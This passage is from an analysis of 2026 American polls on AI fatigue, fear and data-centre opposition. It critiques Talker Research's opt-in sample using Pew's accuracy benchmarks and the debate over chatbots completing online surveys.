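| AP-NORC, October | US adults | AI is developing too fast; about right; too slow | 64% too fast |

Much of the gap between Quinnipiac's 55% and Gallup's 39% probably comes from the answer choices. In Gallup's survey, 52% chose a middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Quinnipiac, which polled a random sample by phone, offered only more harm or more good, and 11% gave no opinion.

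Both polls found that views had become more negative over the previous year. According to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share expecting more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share with no opinion fell by seven points and the share expecting more good fell by four, so the change may have come more from undecided people forming a view than from optimists changing theirs. In Gallup's longer series, the figure fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 and then rose to 39% in 2026, so views have not worsened steadily.

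AI use increased over the same year. The share of adults who had used AI to research something they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who volunteered that they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Another 4% gave no answer about their use, which leaves about 69% who had used AI for something. By the overlap rule, at least 24% of adults (55 + 69 − 100) had used AI and also expected it to do more harm than good in their own daily lives.

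People also worry more about what AI will do to others than to themselves. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned it would make their own job obsolete. Quinnipiac repeated the question about harm in September. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 53% expected more harm, little changed from March.

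The two polls on the pace of AI had almost the same result, 63% in February and 64% in October, but they again offered different choices. Pew offered "not sure", which 16% chose. Among the rest, 75% said that AI was advancing too quickly (63 / 84). AP-NORC's three published answers add up to 99%, so they cover almost everyone. If people who would have said "not sure" mostly chose "about right" in AP-NORC's poll, opinion may not have changed.

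The differences between parties are harder to explain. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans held that view. President Trump, a Republican, had argued against slowing AI down, and some of his supporters may have adopted his position. Different samples and wordings could also explain part of the difference between the polls.

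The questions about pace come closest to measuring tiredness. A programmer who has to learn a new tool every few weeks might say that AI is advancing too quickly because he can't keep up, even if he doesn't expect it to harm anyone.

### Where CNN's "three-quarters" came from

Coverage of a September 2026 CNN poll shows how easily a figure about worry can be misreported. International Business Times' *Americans Are Mostly Fearful, Not Excited, By AI Development, New Poll Shows* (2026) reported that 90% of Americans were more fearful than excited about the rapid development of AI. The Yeshiva World's *AI Anxiety* (2026) and 106.1 FM TALK's *Three In Four Americans Concerned About AI Growth* (2026), which the station's page data label as AI-assisted, both put the figure at three-quarters.

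All three stories are based on one survey, which SSRS conducted and CNN published on 24 September. International Business Times seems to have taken its 90% from a different question than the one about rapid growth. According to The Yeshiva World's fuller summary, nearly nine in ten respondents were more concerned than excited about the possibility that AI could one day surpass human intelligence. International Business Times links to CNN's article, so readers can check, but the radio station gives neither a link to the poll nor the number of people who took part.

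The correct figure still needs care. Respondents had to choose between "fear and concern" and "hope and excitement", and the two answers add up to 100%, so people with mixed feelings had to pick a side. When pollsters ask about the two feelings separately, many people report both. In Verasight's survey, 61% felt anxious and 48% felt excited about what AI could bring to their lives, so at least 9% felt both. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% were very or somewhat concerned and 35% were very or somewhat excited, an overlap of at least 15%. (Verasight asked people to agree or disagree, so acquiescence may have raised both of its figures.)

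CNN's result is good evidence that most Americans feel more fear than hope about AI. It doesn't show that only a quarter have any hope, or that the rest are tired of hearing about AI.

### Do tired people tune out or join a backlash?

Commentators could read the tiredness in two ways, with nearly opposite consequences. Tired people may stop paying attention, as the Swiss did with Brexit stories, and leave decisions about AI to companies and officials. Or their tiredness may be a mild form of a wider backlash against AI, in which case they may be quite ready to act.

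The best evidence that people are tuning out AI is how few voters call it the top issue. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts which issue Congress should make its top priority, and 1% chose AI. But each voter could name only one issue, so someone who cared most about prices and second most about AI was counted only under prices.

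Other evidence suggests that people were still paying attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Shawn Patterson Jr., an analyst at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, who concluded from its survey that most Americans were following AI "and what they see concerns them". Quinnipiac found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who didn't know enough to say whether the people leading AI development represented their interests fell from 54% to 46%, while the share who said they did not rose from 37% to 47%. If people had been tuning out, the "don't know" share would more likely have risen. But the share who thought they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI barely changed, from 47% to 45%, so people's opinions may have hardened without much new reading.

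One argument that there is a backlash is that some people feel companies have forced AI on them. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* quotes a respondent who had switched search engines and personal email to avoid AI. The pollster heard similar complaints across age groups and political affiliations, and argues that many people object mainly to having no choice. This complaint closely resembles "I can never escape it", the answer that 46% of Talker Research's respondents picked.

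Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, is the most visible part of the backlash. International Business Times reports that New York's Democratic governor announced a moratorium on them in July and that Texas's Republican governor paused permits in September. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a majority for each view. The level of opposition that polls find again depends on the answer choices offered. Quinnipiac found 65% against a data centre in their community and 24% in favour, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), whose survey of 1,330 people overlapped in time with Quinnipiac's, found 49% against, 21% in favour and 30% neutral.

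Many of these opponents may not be tired of AI, since people can worry about a higher power bill and still be interested in AI. Of those who opposed a local data centre in Quinnipiac's poll, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that concern about AI's effect on the environment has also grown, from 41% to 53% in a year. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) presented the same poll as a sign of unity, although Democrats accounted for much of the increase.

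CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, so the backlash does not amount to rejection. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

Talker Research's figures show that neither reading fits everyone. About 25% of the sample said they rarely heard about AI or actively avoided it. Even if all of them were among the 54% who were tired of hearing about AI, another 29% of the sample was tired but still noticed AI everywhere, on social media or at work. More than half of the tired respondents therefore hadn't shut the subject out. Only 30% of the sample felt negative about AI, so at least 44% of the tired respondents (24 / 54) had no general dislike that would draw them into a backlash.

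### The November midterm elections

Before the November 2026 congressional elections, nearly two-thirds of registered voters told CNN's pollsters that AI and data centres would be extremely or very important to their choice for Congress. This is much higher than Navigator Research's 1%, mainly because voters in CNN's poll could rate any number of issues as very important. CNN also asked four months later than Navigator, after a summer of disputes over data centres, and included data centres in its question.

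Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. But *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis in the publication Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favouring AI safety did well.

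This result fits neither reading well. Candidates would have had little reason to talk about AI if most people had tuned out, and AI should have decided more races if a backlash had been driving votes. A simpler explanation is that many voters cared about AI but cared more about something else, or saw no way to vote on it. Fortune's report on the AP-NORC poll supports the second possibility. Few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, so a voter alarmed by AI had little reason to switch sides.

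Some people may be resigned. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He still follows the subject closely enough to picture the trucks on his local motorway, but he doesn't sound like part of a movement.

More polls like these can't show which reading is right, because each one questioned different people. CNN's pollsters didn't ask voters whether they were tired of AI, and Talker Research didn't ask its respondents whether they voted. If 54% of the same electorate were tired of AI and 65% called it important to their vote, both could be true of anywhere from 19% to 54% of voters. That means between 35% and 100% of tired voters could consider AI important to their vote. A share near 35% would support the first reading, while one near 100% would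 support the second.

Even that range is generous, because it treats online panel members in March and registered voters in September as one group. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same voters in spring and again after the election how tired they were of AI, how closely they followed it and whether it had changed their vote.

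## Whether the 2,000 respondents stand for Americans

In its story, Talker Research wrote that AI is "seen positively by 40% of the population". The figure comes from 2,000 people who took an online survey for a reward, and they may not resemble other Americans. This matters most for the finding that 54% ever felt tired of AI, because an error of just over four points would turn that majority into a minority. Other polls from the same weeks suggest that Talker Research's respondents used AI about as much as other Americans but viewed it more positively.

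### How the respondents got into the survey

Someone who joined one of Talker Research's opt-in panels would first have seen an offer online, for example on social media. The offer linked to a page describing the rewards and the usual length of the surveys. New members registered, confirmed an email address, and then gave details such as age, gender and region. After that, they got an email whenever a suitable survey opened.

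The "programmatic" respondents didn't have to join a panel and may have accepted the survey during a game that paid them in virtual coins. *AAPOR Report on Online Panels* (Baker, Blumberg and colleagues, 2010) describes a similar method called river sampling, in which people answer a few qualifying questions and the system then sends them to a waiting survey.

Both routes miss many people. Respondents had to be online, see the offer and think a small reward was worth the time. They also had to read English, the language Talker Research uses unless it notes otherwise. A retiree who is bored of AI stories on the evening news may never have come across the survey, and anyone who had already gone offline couldn't have taken it.

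The subject may also have affected who took part. According to Talker Research's methods page, respondents agree to each survey after learning what it is about. If people were told this one covered AI, some who were sick of the subject may have declined, which would make the 54% too low. But the survey also covered money, the year so far and intuition, so they may have been told little about AI.

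Talker Research's staff look for rushed answers, bots and duplicates, and check whether a person's answers are consistent across several surveys, according to the company's FAQ. The company didn't publish how many people it removed from the AI survey.

### What "general population" leaves unknown

The posted questionnaire also uses the label "general population", which means no quotas under the FAQ's definition, although the methods page describes quotas as normal practice.

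Another questionnaire suggests that Talker Research chooses these labels deliberately. The one for *AI and the Everyday* (2026), its survey in ten countries, specifies 2,000 adults per country who are "nationally representative (by age, gender, region)" and lists a quota of 20% Samsung phone users for the United States. The questionnaire for the March survey lists no quotas, so there probably weren't any. But the company sometimes sets quotas to get enough people for a planned breakdown, and it planned five breakdowns for this survey.

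Without quotas or weighting, the age mix of the sample depends on who responded between 5 and 8 March. The 2,000 respondents could include twice as many people under 30 as a representative sample of American adults would, or half as many. Talker Research recorded each respondent's age, gender and state, so it could show the actual mix by publishing a small table.

AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (July 2026) asks pollsters to describe any use of quotas. It also asks those who give no measure of precision for an opt-in sample to say so and to explain what this means for conclusions about the population. The list is newer than the survey, but Talker Research could still address both points by adding two sentences to its story.

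### The margin of error and bias

If Talker Research had drawn 2,000 adults at random and all of them had answered, the margin of error of about 2.2 points would apply. The true figure would probably lie between 51.8% and 56.2%, and the survey would support the claim of "more than half".

That margin describes how much results would vary if a pollster repeated the same random draw many times. In a random draw, being tired of hearing about AI doesn't affect a person's chance of being picked, so the results cluster around the true figure. In an opt-in survey, the chance of taking part may be related to the answer, so the results can cluster around the wrong figure. Surveying 200,000 people would shrink the margin to 0.2 points but wouldn't reduce any such bias.

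A sample with too many heavy internet users could make a minority view look like a majority view. Suppose that 60% of people who spend most of their day online are tired of AI, compared with 45% of everyone else. If heavy users made up 60% of the sample, the survey would find that 54% were tired of AI (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 45). If they made up only 30% of the population, the true figure would be 49.5% (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 45). Weighting by age, gender and region would correct this only as far as those traits predict how much time people spend online.

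The survey could just as easily understate how tired Americans are of hearing about AI, if people who are online all day enjoy hearing about it. Pollsters generally can't tell the direction of the bias from the sample alone.

AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) commits members to generalising about a population only as far as their sampling methods justify. At AAPOR's conference in May, the pollster Gary Langer (2026) repeated the association's older warning that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is "misleading". Talker Research followed that advice and left out the margin, but "40% of the population" is the kind of generalisation the code restricts.

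### How accurate opt-in samples have been

The best test of a sample is to ask people about things that official records or large government surveys already measure. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports such a test from the summer of 2021, with 29,937 respondents. Of the six samples, each with about 5,000 people, three came from panels that recruited members by randomly selecting addresses, and three came from opt-in sources. Pew compared their answers with 28 benchmarks on subjects such as smoking, work, family life and voting.

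| | Three random panels | Three opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 2.6 points | 5.8 points |
| Range of averages between samples | 2.3 to 3.0 | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| Benchmarks missed by more than 5 points | 2 to 5 of 28 | 11 to 17 of 28 |
| Average error for adults under 30 | 3.6 points | 11.2 points |
| Average error for Hispanic adults | 3.6 points | 10.8 points |

The errors for young and Hispanic adults come from 25 of the benchmarks. These errors are a reason to be especially careful with the youngest group if Talker Research publishes its breakdown by age.

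An error of 5.8 points would put the true share of Americans who are tired of hearing about AI at about 48% or 60%. Talker Research's error could be larger than Pew's average, because all three of Pew's opt-in samples had quotas for age, gender, race and education, and Pew then weighted them. It could also be smaller, because the error in Pew's samples varied a lot from one benchmark to another. No official record shows how many Americans are tired of hearing about AI, so nobody can measure the error directly.

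Pew's results fit what Baker and colleagues had concluded a decade earlier, that researchers should avoid opt-in panels when they need accurate figures for a population. Part of their argument is weaker now, because about a third of American adults didn't use the internet regularly at the time and far fewer are offline today. But even people who are online rarely join panels. Baker and colleagues estimated that even a large panel, with 3 million members, included only about 2% of adult internet users.

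### Respondents who aren't answering honestly

Some people in opt-in samples click through questions for the reward. Pew Research Center blamed much of the error in its opt-in samples on "bogus respondents", who mostly say yes whatever the question. When Pew asked 16 yes-or-no questions, an average of 8% of people in the opt-in samples said yes to at least ten, compared with 1% to 2% in the random panels. The opt-in share was 15% among adults under 30 and 19% among Hispanic adults. Many people in the opt-in samples also claimed to have received at least three of four kinds of government benefit, a combination that almost no one has.

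Question 5 is a yes-or-no question, so this kind of respondent would raise the 54%. Suppose that 8% of Talker Research's sample said yes without reading. The other 92% would account for 46 of the 54 points, so exactly half of those people (46 / 92) would have said yes, which is not a majority. This calculation overlaps with the earlier one for acquiescence, so the two corrections shouldn't be added together. Talker Research's checks probably removed some careless people, but a person who clicks yes at a normal speed would pass the speed check.

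More recently, researchers have worried about AI programs that complete surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built such a program and found it could answer like a person and evade the usual methods of detection. Talker Research's checks seem vulnerable to such programs. The company looks for irrelevant text, which modern chatbots rarely write, and for answers given too quickly, which a program can avoid by waiting.

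Westwood's experiment shows that a program can take a survey, which is different from showing that many do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, separate three things that they think he runs together:

- People use a chatbot to help with their answers, usually written ones.
- A person gives an AI program the link to a survey, and the program completes it.
- A program operates on its own inside a panel and keeps up a believable account over many surveys.

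They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. The third is much harder, because good panels track each member's devices and past behaviour. They also dispute a 2026 follow-up by Westwood and Samuel Frederick, which presented evidence of AI use in real surveys. In their view its rate is probably too high, because there is no sign that the researchers first applied the usual methods for catching chatbot-written answers. (One of the five works for Prolific, a survey platform with an interest in the outcome, and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.)

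Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a newer study, which concluded that chatbots are not yet doing so. Two of its authors also work for Prolific, but an outside researcher, Natalia Pinzón, called the work "rigorous". She thought coordinated fraud by people was part of a broader problem.

Human fraud has been documented for longer. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an international trade in which people swap tips on getting into paid surveys and sell each other worker accounts for MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Many suspected bots turned out to be people abroad who knew little English. Talker Research screens out anyone who says they live outside the United States, but a person abroad can falsely select a US state and, being human, can also pass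 a captcha.

For a survey in March 2026, careless and dishonest people were therefore probably a bigger problem than AI programs. Their effect on question 5 is also easier to guess, because people who always say yes push the result up, whereas an AI program imitating an ordinary American could give either answer.

### The case for opt-in polls

Supporters of opt-in polling can fairly argue that random sampling doesn't guarantee a representative sample, because most people a pollster selects at random never take part. Pew acknowledges that it knows each address's chance of selection but not the chance that a selected person will join the panel or answer a survey. YouGov, which runs an opt-in panel, made a similar point in 2016 by referring to Pew's "so-called 'probability panel'".

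Some opt-in election polls have been at least as accurate as polls with random samples, as Baker and colleagues accepted. One member of their task force, Doug Rivers of Stanford University, disagreed with the report's conclusions and had his name taken off it. In Pew's 2021 comparison, the opt-in samples measured turnout in the 2020 presidential election better than the random panels did. Two came within a point of the true figure and the third was three points too high, while the random panels overestimated it by eight or nine points. People who agree to join a random panel are apparently more likely to vote than other Americans.

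Quality also varies between panels. Enns, Goranson and colleagues put Pew's questions to the panel of their own company, Verasight, and reported that it was more accurate than all three of Pew's opt-in samples. They have an interest in that result, but the gap between 5.0 and 6.4 points in Pew's study also shows that suppliers differ. Talker Research doesn't name its supplier.

The last argument for opt-in panels is practical. Goel, Obeng and Rothschild, who tested an opt-in poll with 49 questions from established surveys, point out that polling online volunteers is faster and cheaper than using traditional methods. Without opt-in panels, many small questions about public opinion would go unanswered.

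These arguments mostly support opt-in polls whose results a pollster has carefully adjusted. Even that adjustment relies on strong assumptions, because each person's chance of taking part is "unknown (and unknowable)", as the US government research office OPRE (2024) explains. Talker Research made no adjustment. Baker and colleagues accept opt-in panels for research that doesn't need precise figures, which would allow a claim like "around half of our respondents sometimes feel tired of AI". A claim about "more than half of Americans" needs more precision than the method offers.

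### AI use in other polls

Other polls provide a partial check on the sample. If Talker Research had recruited unusually many AI enthusiasts, its figures for AI use should be higher than those in other polls. All the polls below took place between February and early April 2026.

| Poll | Dates | Respondents | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist and YouGov | 13–16 February | Americans, online | Has used AI | 63% |
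| Pew | 17–23 February | 5,119 adults, random panel | Ever uses a chatbot | 49% |
| NBC News | 27 February–3 March | 1,000 registered voters, by phone or text | Used a platform such as ChatGPT in the past two or three months | 56% |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos | 3–5 March | 2,021 adults, random panel | Used AI in the past week | About 50% |
| Talker Research | 5–8 March | 2,000 adults, opt-in | Uses AI at least rarely | 69% |
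| Quinnipiac | March | 1,397 adults, random phone sample | Has used AI tools for at least one purpose | About 69% |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April | 1,099 adult citizens, online | Uses AI tools, even if less than monthly | 65% |

The February figure from the Economist poll is in YouGov (2026), and the later figure is the sum of six answers in YouGov's spring survey. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) gives the dates and sample for the Epoch AI poll. The 50% figure comes from a news report carried by Ground News about a poll of 2,000 adults by the same two organisations, apparently the Talker Research survey.

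The four polls with broad questions range from 63% to 69%. The other three asked narrower questions, about chatbots or recent use, and got lower results. Quinnipiac's figure best supports Talker Research's, because it is almost identical and comes from a random sample. YouGov's panel also consists of paid volunteers, so it could share some of Talker Research's faults.

Talker Research also came close to YouGov on frequent use, finding that 16% used AI every day, while YouGov found that 18% used it at least daily. The Talker survey does not appear to have attracted an unusual number of heavy users.

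Like Pew's figures on contact with AI, these results leave out AI that people don't recognise. Talker Research evidently knew this, because in *AI and the Everyday* it asked people whether they used AI on their phones every day, then listed features such as autocorrect and spam-call blocking. It told anyone who picked one that they were all examples of AI.

### Feelings about AI in other polls

Feelings about AI differed much more than use did. The middle column of the next table combines answers such as "neutral", "neither" and "equally positive and negative", and leaves out people who weren't sure.

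| Poll | What people rated | Positive | Middle | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist and YouGov, February | AI's overall effect on the economy | 16% | 24% | 45% |
| Pew, February | AI's impact on society over the next 20 years | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| Pew, February | AI's impact on "you, personally" over the next 20 years | 23% | 27% | 31% |
| NBC News, February–March | Feelings towards AI | 26% | 27% | 46% |
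| Talker Research, March | Feelings about the technology, based on what people know about AI today | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| YouGov, March–April | AI's effects on society | 31% | 17% | 46% |
| YouGov, March–April | AI's effects on "your own life" | 31% | 28% | 28% |

Talker Research is the only pollster here that found clearly more positive than negative views. Unlike Talker Research, most of the others asked what AI will do in future, often to the whole country. Many people who find a chatbot useful also expect AI to take jobs, so they could tell Talker Research they feel positive and tell Pew they expect negative effects.

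YouGov's results show how much it matters whether a question asks about society or people's own lives. The share expecting negative effects was 46% for society and 28% for their own lives. Sampling can't explain this 18-point gap, because the same 1,099 people answered both questions. In Pew's survey the gap was 9 points. YouGov's 28% is close to Talker Research's 30%, but its positive figure for people's own lives was still 9 points lower than Talker Research's.

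Wording is a much weaker explanation for the difference from NBC News (2026). NBC asked people to rate their feelings towards "AI, that is Artificial Intelligence" on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative, which is nearly the same task as Talker Research's question 2. NBC's survey ended two days before Talker Research's began. In NBC's survey, 46% of respondents felt negative and 26% felt positive, compared with 30% and 40% in Talker Research's. If both samples had been random, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points.

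NBC polled registered voters rather than all adults, but that can't account for the whole gap. Even if only two-thirds of adults are registered, NBC's result implies that about 31% of all adults are registered voters who feel negative about AI (0.67 × 46%). The national figure would then be slightly above Talker Research's 30% even if every unregistered adult felt positive or neutral.

The surrounding questions could have affected the answers. NBC's respondents rated AI in a randomly ordered list, mostly of politicians, parties and political controversies. More people felt negative than positive about nearly everything on it, and AI's net rating was worse than that of the immigration agency ICE and slightly better than the Democratic Party's. Perhaps a list like this puts people in a critical mood, though they rated Pope Leo warmly. Talker Research's respondents had just read "it feels like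 I can never escape it", which should have made them less positive about AI, if it had any effect.

Another possible cause is the order of the answers. Talker Research listed "Very positively" first and, unlike Pew Research Center, gave no instruction to reverse the list for some people. People who carelessly picked the first answer would have made AI look more popular. But only 16% chose the first answer to question 3, about how often they used AI, so at most 16% can have picked the first answer every time. NBC's scale also started with "very positive", so the order alone doesn't explain the gap.

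Wording probably explains most of the difference from Pew and YouGov, and sampling probably explains a good part of the difference from NBC. For example, Talker Research's respondents may have been younger than the population, and in the Economist poll younger adults were more likely than older ones to trust AI. YouGov's paid volunteers were as negative about AI's effects on society as NBC's voters were about AI itself, so opt-in recruitment alone doesn't make a sample friendly to AI. Talker Research's lack of weighting, or its programmatic respondents, may have made its sample friendlier.

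### Which way the 54% could be wrong

If the respondents liked AI more than Americans in general do, the 54% may be too low, because people who dislike AI are probably more likely to be tired of hearing about it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 83% of those who felt negative about AI were tired of hearing about it, along with 41% of everyone else. If 46% of Americans feel negative, as in NBC's poll, about 60% would be tired of hearing about AI (0.46 × 83 + 0.54 × 41). If tiredness and dislike are unrelated, the figure would stay at 54%.

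People who said yes without reading would have the opposite effect, so the true figure could be as low as about 50%. Both errors may be present and may partly cancel out, but they are unlikely to do so exactly.

Talker Research could narrow this range with the data it already has. It could weight the answers by age, gender and region, and publish the 54% figure before and after weighting. It could also compare panel members with programmatic respondents. Finally, it could check how many people said they had done nearly everything on the survey's long lists, from falling in love to getting a prenuptial agreement. If removing those people barely changed the 54% figure, careless answers would be a less likely explanation for the majority.
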